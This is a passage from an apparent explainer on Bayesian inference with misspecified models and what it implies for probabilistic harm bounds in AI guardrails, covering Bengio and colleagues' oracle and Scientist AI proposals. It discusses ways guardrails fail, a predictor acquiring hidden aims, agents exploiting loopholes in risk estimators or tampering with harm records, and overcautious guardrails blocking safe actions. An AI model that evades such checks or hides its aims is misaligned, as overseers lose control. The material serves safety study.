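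There may also be several closest candidates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain more than one point, and gives an example in which it never converges. This can happen with a fair coin if the only candidates are a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the second candidate by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for one of two equally wrong candidates. Over a long enough run, the posterior will swing to near-certainty in the other candidate and back again.

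*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) describes overconfident posterior probabilities in prominent applications to real data in economics and neuroscience, and notes that a moderate change in the sample can easily shift the probability to another model. The risk of overconfidence is greatest when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are very flexible, and when they understate the variability of the data.

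When a system acts, the closest candidate also depends on its actions. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents with misspecified world models and weights the KL divergence by how often the agent takes each action, since its actions determine which data it receives. An agent can then settle into behaviour that keeps producing data that fit its wrong model. Something similar can happen with the platform if the floor is level near the mark and slopes further out. As long as the controller keeps the platform near the mark, a model with a level floor fits perfectly.

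### Credible intervals with the wrong width

A Bayesian analysis usually reports a credible interval, a range that contains the parameter with a given posterior probability, such as 95 percent. When the model is right and the data are plentiful, a 95 percent credible interval also has 95 percent coverage, meaning that it contains the true parameter in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that credible intervals generally lack this coverage when the model is wrong. Even as an estimate of where the closest candidate lies, the interval has the right centre but may have the wrong width.

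One example is a normal model with an unknown mean and an assumed standard deviation of 1. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample mean, whatever the real spread of the data. If the real standard deviation is 2, the interval contains the true mean only 67 percent of the time, and if it is 10, only 16 percent. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9 percent of the time.

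A statistician can correct the interval's width by estimating the spread from the data. The corrected interval then has the right coverage for the parameter of the closest candidate model. That may be enough if the parameter is an average, but a failure probability usually depends on the tail of the distribution, and the closest model's tail can be very wrong.

### The right variance and the wrong tail

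Suppose disturbances follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped distribution with much heavier tails than the normal, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The engineer fits normal distributions with unknown mean and variance. The expected log-likelihood of a normal with mean μ and variance σ² is

−½ log(2πσ²) − E[(x − μ)²]/(2σ²),

which depends on the true distribution only through its mean and variance. It is largest when μ and σ² equal the true values, so the standard normal is the closest candidate. It would be the closest for any other distribution with the same mean and variance, whatever its tails. There is no problem of convergence either, since Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, shows that exponential families, which include the normal, behave well even when the model is wrong.

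The posterior therefore settles on the right mean and variance. Under the standard normal, a deviation of more than six standard deviations has a probability of 2 × 10^−9, or one in 500 million, but the true probability is 0.0019, about one in 500.

More data makes this worse. For simplicity, let the mean be known, use the standard uninformative prior for the variance, and suppose that the sample variance comes out at exactly 1. The posterior-averaged probability of a deviation beyond six is then:

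| Number of observations | Posterior-averaged probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00013 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^−8 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^−9 |
| Unlimited | 2 × 10^−9 |
| *True probability* | *0.0019* |

With ten observations, the posterior still gives some weight to large variances, which supply most of the tail probability. More data removes that weight, so the average tail probability moves away from the true value. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) makes the general point that more data reduces the effect of a poor prior but generally does not fix a wrong model.

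The posterior's credible interval for the variance is also too narrow, even though the posterior converges to the correct value. The interval narrows in proportion to 1/√n, but the error of the sample variance shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/3) because this t distribution has an infinite fourth moment, so the interval's coverage falls towards zero as n grows.

How much this matters for a certificate depends on what its proof assumes about the disturbances. If the platform's disturbances have this t distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.01, the bound of 0.01 from B = x² still holds, because its proof uses only the mean and the variance. The proof of the one-in-eight-million bound from B = x⁶ requires a finite sixth moment, which the t distribution doesn't have. The platform's actual failure probability over 100 steps is about one in 24,000, some 350 times the x⁶ bound, and nearly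 all of it comes from single huge disturbances.

### When the posterior misses the closest model

In the t example, the posterior concentrates on the best normal distribution. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes an ordinary regression problem in which the posterior fails to concentrate on the best of its models over a wide range of sample sizes.

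A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. If it lands heads, the point is "easy", meaning that all the inputs and the outcome are exactly zero. If it lands tails, the inputs are independent normal draws, and the outcome is a tenth of the sum of the first four, plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The candidates are linear models that use the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50, with the same noise variance at every data point. They are all wrong, because half the points have no noise. But the model with four inputs and a noise variance of 1/40 has the right regression function and the right average variance. It is also the closest to the truth in KL divergence.

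When Grünwald and van Ommen run the same analysis on data without easy points and with a noise variance of 1/40 throughout, the model is correct and standard Bayesian inference does very well. With the easy points, it favours models with far too many inputs, predicts badly, and underestimates its errors. It eventually recovers, but recovery takes much longer when up to 100 inputs are allowed. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs it would never recover, though they say their experiments only suggest this. The theorems on convergence to the closest candidate don't rule out a permanent failure, since their conditions are stricter for wrong models than for correct ones.

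This happens because an average of bad models can fit better than the best single model. Every candidate has constant noise, but the posterior average of many complicated candidates has a small variance at the easy points and a larger one elsewhere. This gives the average a high likelihood, even though most of its members are poor. In one run, the average outperformed the best single model after about 90 observations by a margin that would have had probability below e^−30, or about 10^−13, if the model and prior had been right. The data were overwhelming evidence against the whole family, but the posterior probabilities did not reflect this.

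### Giving the data less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to temper the likelihood, which means raising it to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the usual posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Statisticians call the method generalized Bayesian inference. For a small enough η, the tempered posterior is the same as an ordinary posterior for a different family that contains the truth, so the usual convergence results apply.

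The right η depends on the unknown true distribution. The SafeBayes algorithm estimates it by trying several values. For each value, it goes through the data in order. At every step it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points and scores how well a single model drawn at random from that posterior predicts the next point. It then selects the η with the best total score. Scoring single models instead of their average removes the advantage that the bad models had as a mixture.

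In the experiment with easy points, SafeBayes needs about twice as much data as it does with the correct model to reach the same accuracy. Half the points carry almost no information, so no method could be expected to do much better. When the model is correct, SafeBayes is only slightly worse than standard inference. The existing proof that SafeBayes finds a suitable η requires bounded likelihood ratios between the candidates. In their supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen call relying on SafeBayes beyond such conditions a leap of faith.

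Tempering brings the posterior back to the closest candidate, which doesn't help if that candidate has the wrong tail. In the t example, it makes n observations count as ηn. With 1,000 observations and η = 0.1, the averaged probability of a deviation beyond six is 3 × 10^−8, the same as with 100 observations and no tempering. To keep that probability at 0.00013, η would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n, and more data would then no longer narrow the posterior. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves more generally that tempering does not affect the posterior's predictions in moderate to large samples.

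### Checks from outside the posterior

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that evidence against a whole family of models has to come from a step that is not Bayesian updating. They recommend posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates data sets of the same size as the real one, and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulated data. The comparison can be a graph or a number, such as the posterior predictive p-value, which is the share of simulations in which some statistic is more extreme than in the real data. Calculating this p-value requires no rival model. Gelman and Shalizi also recommend comparing the fitted model with data not used to fit it.

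Their example is a model of how income affects voting in the United States. The first version let states differ in how Republican they were but gave income the same effect everywhere. They never calculated the probability that a model was true. Instead, they graphed the survey data against the fitted curves and saw that the effect of income was not the same everywhere. A version in which the effect varied by state showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

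The result of a check depends on what it measures. In the t example, the sample variance will always look fine because the normal model has been fitted to it. Gelman (2014) describes this as a general weakness of comparing a model with the data used to fit it. The largest deviation is far more revealing. The chance that at least one of 1,000 draws lies beyond six standard deviations is 85 percent under the t distribution, but about two in a million under the fitted normal.

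But suppose the disturbances are normal except that one step in a million brings a jolt large enough to cause a failure. A sample of 1,000 steps will contain no jolt 99.9 percent of the time, and the normal model will then pass every check. Yet the platform's probability of failing within 100 steps is about one in 10,000, roughly 800 times the x⁶ bound. Gelman and Shalizi accept that passing a check is evidence for a model only to the extent that the check would probably have exposed an error.

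Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that models need checking but objects to using p-values without an alternative model. He simulates 50 data points from a curve with heavy-tailed noise and fits a straight line with normal noise. The curvature is visible, but a reasonable statistic for it gives a p-value of 0.116, which would not usually justify rejecting the line. An analyst could keep trying statistics until one gave the desired answer. Kruschke instead adds a quadratic term and replaces the normal noise with a Student t whose degrees of freedom are unknown. Under the new posterior, the quadratic coefficient is between 0.20 and 0.26 with 95 percent probability, and the estimated noise distribution has very heavy tails.

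The same expansion would solve the t example, since the true distribution would then be among the candidates. Kruschke is right that a specific alternative gives a clearer answer than a p-value, but somebody has to think of that alternative first. In his reply, he suggests that thinking of it may itself be Bayesian, if human perception works by weighing a vast store of possible patterns. But the engineer's reported failure probability still comes from a written list of models, and the expanded list may also leave out the true model.

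### What newer methods guarantee about rare events

Much recent work aims to make Bayesian inference robust to wrong models, and most of it focuses on average predictions. Some of this work seeks better ways to choose η, including posterior predictive checks. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that these checks cannot identify η in a standard regression model with normal noise. If the noise variance is known, the p-value is the same for every η. If it is unknown and has the usual uninformative prior, the p-value doesn't depend on the data, so the check would pick the same η whatever the data.

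A more promising idea is to stop the posterior from collapsing onto one model. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) constructs a posterior that converges to the weighted average of candidate models that predicts best. This posterior concentrates on the truth as usual if the model is correct, but stays spread out however much data arrives if the model is wrong in a way that matters.

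The t example suits this method unusually well because a Student t distribution is exactly an average of normals with different variances. The best average of normals is therefore the true distribution, including its tail. But the guarantee concerns overall predictive performance, to which rare events contribute little, and in any real sample the weight on large variances would depend on a few extreme observations. Averaging mean-zero candidates also still leaves out the platform's constant push.

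*Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values beyond a high threshold. From this it derives a posterior for extreme quantiles, the levels that observations very rarely exceed. As data accumulate, the posterior converges to the true quantiles and its shape approaches a normal distribution. In simulations on common time-series models, its credible regions were more accurate than those of a naive Bayesian approach.

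That is a guarantee about rare events that doesn't require a correct model for the bulk of the data. It does require the tail beyond the largest observations to follow the same pattern as just above the threshold. The t distribution meets this condition, but the one-in-a-million jolt doesn't. Until the first jolt happens, the data beyond the threshold are those of an ordinary normal distribution, so the method will extrapolate a normal tail.

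## What do Bayesian harm bounds for AI guardrails prove?

The average probability of harm across a posterior can be low even when one of the candidate theories predicts disaster. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 1 percent predicts certain harm from some action, and all the other theories predict none. The average is then 1 percent, which is far too low if that theory is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore derive a more cautious figure from the posterior. They intend it for a guardrail, a program that checks every action an AI system proposes and blocks those whose probability of harm may be too high.

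The reasoning behind these bounds can be illustrated with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The correct member may lose a vote, but if the committee adopts the highest harm estimate of any member, that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so most of the work is deciding which ones are plausible enough to include.

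All the harm bounds in the paper assume realizability, with the true theory on a countable list of candidates.

### Independent data

In the simplest case, the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the theory's posterior probability by the harm probability that the theory assigns to the proposed action. It picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as its bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

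1. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1. From some point on, it is therefore higher than that of any other theory.
2. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its posterior is no higher. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high.

For example, suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and a harm probability of 0.01, and a rival has a posterior of 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.1. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.006 for the true theory and 0.03 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's 0.1, which overestimates the true harm probability.

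The bound can fail until the true theory has the highest posterior. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.3, while a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.05. The products are 0.03 and 0.045, so the guardrail uses the rival's harm probability of 0.05, which is a sixth of the true one.

The theorem doesn't give the time at which the true theory becomes the most probable, and nobody can observe it. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the KL divergence of the true theory from the rival. If the true theory starts with a prior of 2^−20, about one in a million, and the rival with a prior of one half, the log odds must rise by 13.2 for the true theory to catch up. With a KL divergence of 0.01 per observation, that takes about 1,300 observations. But if the theories differ only in how often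 a dangerous jolt occurs, once in a million steps under the true theory and half as often under the rival, the divergence is 1.9 × 10^−7 and the true theory needs about 68 million observations.

The theorem also requires each theory to give a different distribution for the data, so it doesn't apply when two theories agree about everything observable and disagree only about harm.

### Data that depend on the system's own actions

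An AI system that acts in the world affects what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The system may then never see the data that would distinguish the true theory from competing theories, so the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues show that this probability is still unlikely to fall very far.

Let π be the current posterior probability of the true theory. By Bayes' rule, an observation z multiplies 1/π by mix(z)/true(z). Here true(z) is the probability of z under the true theory, and mix(z) is the posterior-weighted average of its probabilities under all the theories. Since z really comes from the true theory, the expected value of this factor is

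Σ true(z) × mix(z)/true(z) = Σ mix(z) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory. So 1/π is a supermartingale, like the process behind the platform's certificate, and Ville's inequality applies again. The probability that 1/π ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

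In general, no better guarantee is possible. Suppose there are two theories, and the true one has a small prior. The true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, while the other gives it a probability of 1. If that observation occurs and the theories agree about everything afterwards, the true theory's posterior probability stays near δ times its prior forever.

One way to use this result is to take the largest product of posterior and harm probability, as before, and divide it by δ times the true theory's prior. This gives an upper bound on the true harm probability, but the bound is often above 1. The better method uses a set of plausible theories with a cutoff α. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories. That combined posterior is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is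 in the set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every step. In that case, the highest harm probability under any theory in the set is a valid bound for every possible action at every step.

### How small the cutoff has to be

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 2^−20, and the designers want the bound to hold with 99 percent probability, so that δ = 0.01. Then α has to be below

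0.01 × 2^−20 = 9.5 × 10^−9,

or about one in 105 million. A theory with a posterior of one in 100 million is then enough to block an action by itself. If the most probable theory has a posterior of one half, the set can contain up to 73 million theories, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The cruder bound, with division by δ times the prior, avoids the set but multiplies every product by 105 million. To certify a harm probability of 1 percent, even a theory with a posterior near 1 would have to give a harm probability below 10^−10.

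The designers also don't know the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true. They have to choose α for the least probable theory they want to be protected against.

If the guardrail permits only actions whose harm bound is at most C, the total probability of harm over T actions is at most δ + TC. The δ term covers histories in which the true theory drops out of the set, where the bound may be badly wrong. Guaranteeing a total below one in a million requires δ below 10^−6 and α below 10^−12.

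More data usually shrinks the set. If a rival theory starts with the same probability as the true one and the KL divergence is 0.01 per observation, the rival falls to 1/105,000,000 of the true theory's probability after about 1,850 observations on average. But a theory that predicts the same observations as the true one never loses probability relative to it, even if it predicts catastrophe for the next action.

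This persistence is useful when the record of harm can be tampered with. Suppose H means that harm has occurred in one theory, and that somebody has recorded harm in another. The two theories make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so the data cannot favour either. With a small enough α, both are very likely to be in the set until the recording first fails. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

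### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 arms. Each arm is described by 10 features that are present or absent at random. A hidden vector of zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, and all 2^10 = 1,024 possible vectors are equally probable at the start. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety.

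Each setting ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, and a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit C. If it removed all ten, the episode ended. The four guardrails differed in their estimates:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True theory | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
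| Posterior average | Average over all theories | No deaths at small C, many at larger C; usually less reward than cheating |
| Largest product | Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, though its assumptions do not hold here |
| Plausible set | Most pessimistic theory in the set | Few deaths and little reward at small α, many deaths at large α |

The many deaths at C = 0.1 are expected even when the guardrail uses the true probability of harm, because an agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has about a 93 percent chance of dying.

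For the plausible set, raising α at first increases both reward and deaths. At C = 0.1 and high α, however, early deaths become so frequent that they start to reduce the reward. At intermediate α, the plausible set does about as well as the posterior average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both.

A small α is so restrictive because all the theories are equally probable at the first step. With α below 1/1,024, the set therefore contains all of them, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. By my calculation the explosion threshold is about 4.1, and at C = 0.1 the guardrail then permits only arms with at most two of the ten features. In 57 percent of episodes no such arm exists, so the episode ends before the agent acts.

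The experiment also favours the posterior average because it draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. This match, which a real AI system does not have, makes the averaged harm probabilities exactly right over many episodes.

In a separate test, an agent chose arms at random, without a guardrail or explosions, and Bengio and colleagues counted how often the plausible set's estimate was at least the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees this in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases, so it guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. At larger α, the estimate was still high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But this good overall rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

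A guardrail needs to be right about dangerous actions. A high average success rate is weak evidence of this, especially if the agent prefers actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, as a reward-seeking agent well might. Where the theorem applies, it avoids this problem because it covers all actions at once.

### When the true theory is not on the list

Both the proofs and the experiment include the true theory, τ*, among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result can be adapted to other cases by replacing τ* with the "theories with minimum relative entropy to τ*". Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence, so this is the concentration on the nearest wrong model described earlier. Even where the adapted result holds, it makes the harm bound valid only for the nearest theory, which may be wrong about harm.

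For example, suppose the floor under the platform is level within half a unit of the mark, but beyond that it tilts and pushes the platform outwards by 0.1 per step. The engineer has 1,000 observations, all from near the mark, and three theories. In all three, the floor is level everywhere, and their noise levels are 0.0098, 0.01 (the true level) and 0.0102.

All three theories fit the data, the middle one practically as well as the truth, because the platform stays away from the slope.

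Now an AI system proposes to hold the platform at 0.6 instead of at the mark. Under all three theories, the probability of failure within 100 steps is below 10^−60. In the real world, the platform reaches the slope after about 17 steps and the failure line about seven steps later. Lowering α makes no difference, because the failure probability is below 10^−60 even under the most pessimistic theory.

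If the engineer adds the sloping floor as a fourth theory with a prior of 2^−20, the two ways of using the posterior come apart:

| Estimated probability of harm | Slope not on the list | Slope on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | below 10^−60 | about 10^−6 |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α = 10^−9 | below 10^−60 | about 1 |
| *Actual probability of harm* | *about 1* | *about 1* |

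The pessimistic guardrail protects against an improbable theory, as long as somebody has listed it. But it would also block the same move if the floor were level everywhere, and no amount of data from near the mark would change that. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

They suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That paper studies an idealised learner that chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over a set of plausible world models. Under an assumption about its class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic learner avoids causing unprecedented events with probability at least 1 − δ. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the learner can hand control to a mentor, such as a human. In the long run, it does at least as well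 as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In the platform example, a mentor would provide the missing data only if they moved the platform safely to 0.6.

### A list of every theory that can be written down

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the assumption behind these results as a "sufficiently broad prior". The broadest version appears in the Scientist AI proposal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents as an alternative to AI agents. A Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories about causes and effects, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems.

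The theories are statements of any length in natural or formal language. The prior falls exponentially with length, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Every theory that someone could write down has positive prior probability, which makes realizability much more believable than it is for an engineer's short list of theories.

But the true theory's prior may now be extremely small. A prior of 2^−20 corresponds to a description of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, or about 125 characters, the pessimistic guardrail needs an α below 10^−303 for δ = 0.01. A realistic description of a warehouse or an economy would take far more bits. With α that small, the set would include almost any far-fetched theory that fits the data, and the guardrail would block nearly everything.

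The Scientist AI proposal mostly relies on averages instead, though its guardrail may also reject an action that is harmful under any plausible reading of the safety rules. Averaging avoids the tiny cutoff, but it gives very little weight to a true theory with a low probability.

In practice, no computer can go through all the theories, so a neural network has to learn to sample the good ones. A theory that the network never samples has no effect on the guardrail, just as if its prior were zero. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can make educated guesses from the mountains already found, but can never be sure of having found them all. The researchers propose giving the system every existing scientific theory, so that it at least misses nothing that people have already thought of.

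They also argue that a Scientist AI becomes more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the posterior given the available data. In the platform example, a Scientist AI with unlimited computing power would reproduce the 10^−6 in the table exactly.

### Safety relative to the posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this proposal into a formal safety argument. They distinguish the true distribution of events, P*, which nobody knows, from P_n, the posterior after updating a broad prior on a fixed dataset of n records. A neural network Q, the predictor, learns to approximate P_n. They call it honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on what effects the answers might have. They acknowledge that an honest answer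 can therefore be wrong.

The dataset records measurements as facts. For a claim on a website, it records only that somebody wrote it, and Q has to infer whether the claim is true. This is meant to teach Q to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses Q to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, over its whole deployment behind this guardrail, it raises the log odds of harm by more than a limit A_safe. With a limit of 0.69, for example, a predictor is dangerous if its deployment more than doubles the odds of harm. The probabilities in this definition come from P_n.

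The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from P_n, and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

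After any amount of training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R. The overall probability of producing a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit. If R were 10^−12 and C_bad were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a billion.

That would be a probability over training runs, not a rate of harm in deployment, and nobody can currently calculate it. Bengio and colleagues state that neither R nor C_bad is directly computable in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands, which could show that R is large but not, by itself, that R is small.

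The difference between P_n and P* remains even if training succeeds completely. Suppose P_n comes from the platform's records near the mark, the slope has a prior of 2^−20, and Q equals P_n exactly. The probability of harm from moving to 0.6 is then about 10^−6. The definition replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum to avoid infinite log odds. If that minimum is 10^−5, the move does not raise the log odds. The guardrail permits the move and the platform fails, even though Q is not dangerous by the definition.

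Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that whether the data contain enough information for P_n to recognise the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They assume realizability, meaning that at least one causal model in their class is correct, and defend this assumption by the generality of language, mathematics and computer code. That answers the worry that the truth is impossible to express, but in the platform example the truth is easy to express and the data contain no information about it.

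### Objections to the honest predictor

Bengio and colleagues spend much of the paper answering objections, most of them about whether Q could develop aims of its own. For example, Q might try to make the world more predictable so that its predictions are more accurate. They reply that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. The dataset is fixed, and the developers choose between versions of Q only by how well each version fits it. Records of what happened after deployment can only go into the dataset for a new training run. This removes the most direct incentive to steer events. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal version of the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

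Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. One reply is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might gradually harm 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10^−20,000.

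Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the reason to expect a small R depends heavily on something like independence. Neural networks tend to make related errors on related questions. If 1 percent of predictors shared a blind spot for slow psychological harm, they could misjudge all 10,000 turns at once, and R would be at least 10^−2. The appendix covers this possibility in general terms, since its estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

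A related worry is that Q may contain knowledge that its stated reasoning leaves out. The design requires Q to reason through explicit statements that people can inspect, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem. They argue that a hidden aim would still need a coordinated pattern of errors to cause harm, so this reply again depends on such patterns being rare.

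The posterior might favour a theory in which a malicious agent generated the data. In their view, that would make the guardrail more cautious, because such a theory predicts harm. This is convincing if the theory describes the agent's plans correctly, but less so if it fits all the past data and predicts that a dangerous action is harmless. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory is better protected in the second case than one that averages, because adding a reassuring theory to its set cannot lower the highest harm probability.

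Exact Bayesian inference is also far beyond any computer, so Q will always contain errors. The paper proposes using wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Margins work best against errors unrelated to the choice of action. The oracle paper raises as an open problem the harder case where the agent proposing actions has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

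People can also build an agent around an honest predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answer. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online commentary, treats this as a governance problem because no theorem about training can stop someone from doing it. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

A guardrail that checks one answer at a time can permit a large total risk. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail keeps the total below A_safe when Q equals P_n, and say developers would have to check this for each deployment. They mention a fixed risk budget for a limited number of answers as one option.

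## Does certifying against a set of models close the gap?

A guardrail that adopts the highest harm estimate among its plausible theories ignores how probable each of them is, once it has decided which to include. Robust control and robust verification go further and use no probabilities between models at all. The engineer describes a set of models and proves a bound that holds for every one of them, so the certified number is an upper bound on

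sup over M in the set of (probability of failure within T steps under M),

where the supremum (sup) is the largest of these probabilities, or the limit they approach if none is largest. The claim is now:

*If the world behaves as some model in the set, then the probability of failure within T steps is at most p.*

Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

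The truth must still lie in the set. But that is a much weaker assumption than having the true process on a list of candidates, because nobody has to write the true process down. The statement "something pushes the platform by at most 0.05 per step" covers pushes that depend on temperature, on position or on everything that has happened so far, in ways too complicated for anyone to describe. (Researchers dispute whether anyone can find a set that is both wide enough and useful for an open-ended domain such as an economy.)

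The proof from the first section needs one change. The expected danger level must rise by at most c under every model in the set, and Ville's inequality then gives the same bound.

### The platform with an unknown push

Suppose the noise is as modelled, but an unknown push d of size at most b also acts at every step:

x' = 0.9x + d + w.

With the old certificate B = x² and b = 0.05, the worst-case c is 0.0133, and the bound over 100 steps is 1.33, which is empty. The engineer can do better by splitting the position into a part z that comes from the noise and a part y that comes from the push:

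z' = 0.9z + w and y' = 0.9y + d.

As before, the controller's pull limits the total effect of a push to ten times its size, so y never exceeds 10b. The platform can therefore fail only if the noise alone moves z a distance of 1 − 10b. The certificate (z/(1 − 10b))² gives the engineer a bound of 0.01/(1 − 10b)² over 100 steps. This bound holds even if the push changes at every step in the most harmful way.

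| Largest push b | Bound from the square | Bound from the sixth power | Actual failure probability for the worst push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 × 10^−7 | below 10^−400 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 7.7 × 10^−6 | below 10^−100 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.0019 | below 10^−15 |
| 0.09 | 1 (empty) | 0.12 | below 0.002 |
| 0.1 | empty | empty | above 0.7 |

A wider set of models is more likely to include the true one, but the failure bound it gives is less likely to be useful. At b = 0.08, most of the increase in the bound comes from the loose certificate, and an engineer who trusts the normal distribution's tails can remove much of that increase by using the sixth power. At b = 0.1, the set includes the pushed world from the first section, where the platform fails more than 70 percent of the time, so even a better certificate cannot give a valid bound below 0.7.

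*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses a similar step for more complicated systems. It shows that the worst failure probability over a set of distributions is at most the nominal model's probability of entering an enlarged failure region. To know how much to enlarge the region, the engineer needs a limit on how strongly disturbances affect safety. If no formula gives that limit, the method estimates it from data, which adds another chance of error.

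### Intervals on transition probabilities

The usual starting point for a system with finitely many states is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. An interval Markov decision process gives only a lower and an upper limit for each of these probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the worst-case calculation as a game against an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, who picks the least favourable probabilities the limits allow.

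Suppose a warehouse robot's next step can leave it on a dry floor, on a wet floor or in a collision. An earlier round of the calculation has given the worst-case probability of failure within n steps from each of these states.

| Next state | Allowed probability | Failure probability from there | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Wet floor | 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
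| Collision | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

One step of robust value iteration finds the opponent's choice as follows.

1. Give every next state its lower limit. These add up to 0.741, which leaves 0.259 to distribute.
2. Start with the most dangerous state. Raising the collision probability to its upper limit uses 0.009 and leaves 0.25.
3. Go on to the next most dangerous. Raising the wet floor to its upper limit uses 0.21 and leaves 0.04.
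4. The dry floor gets the remaining 0.04.

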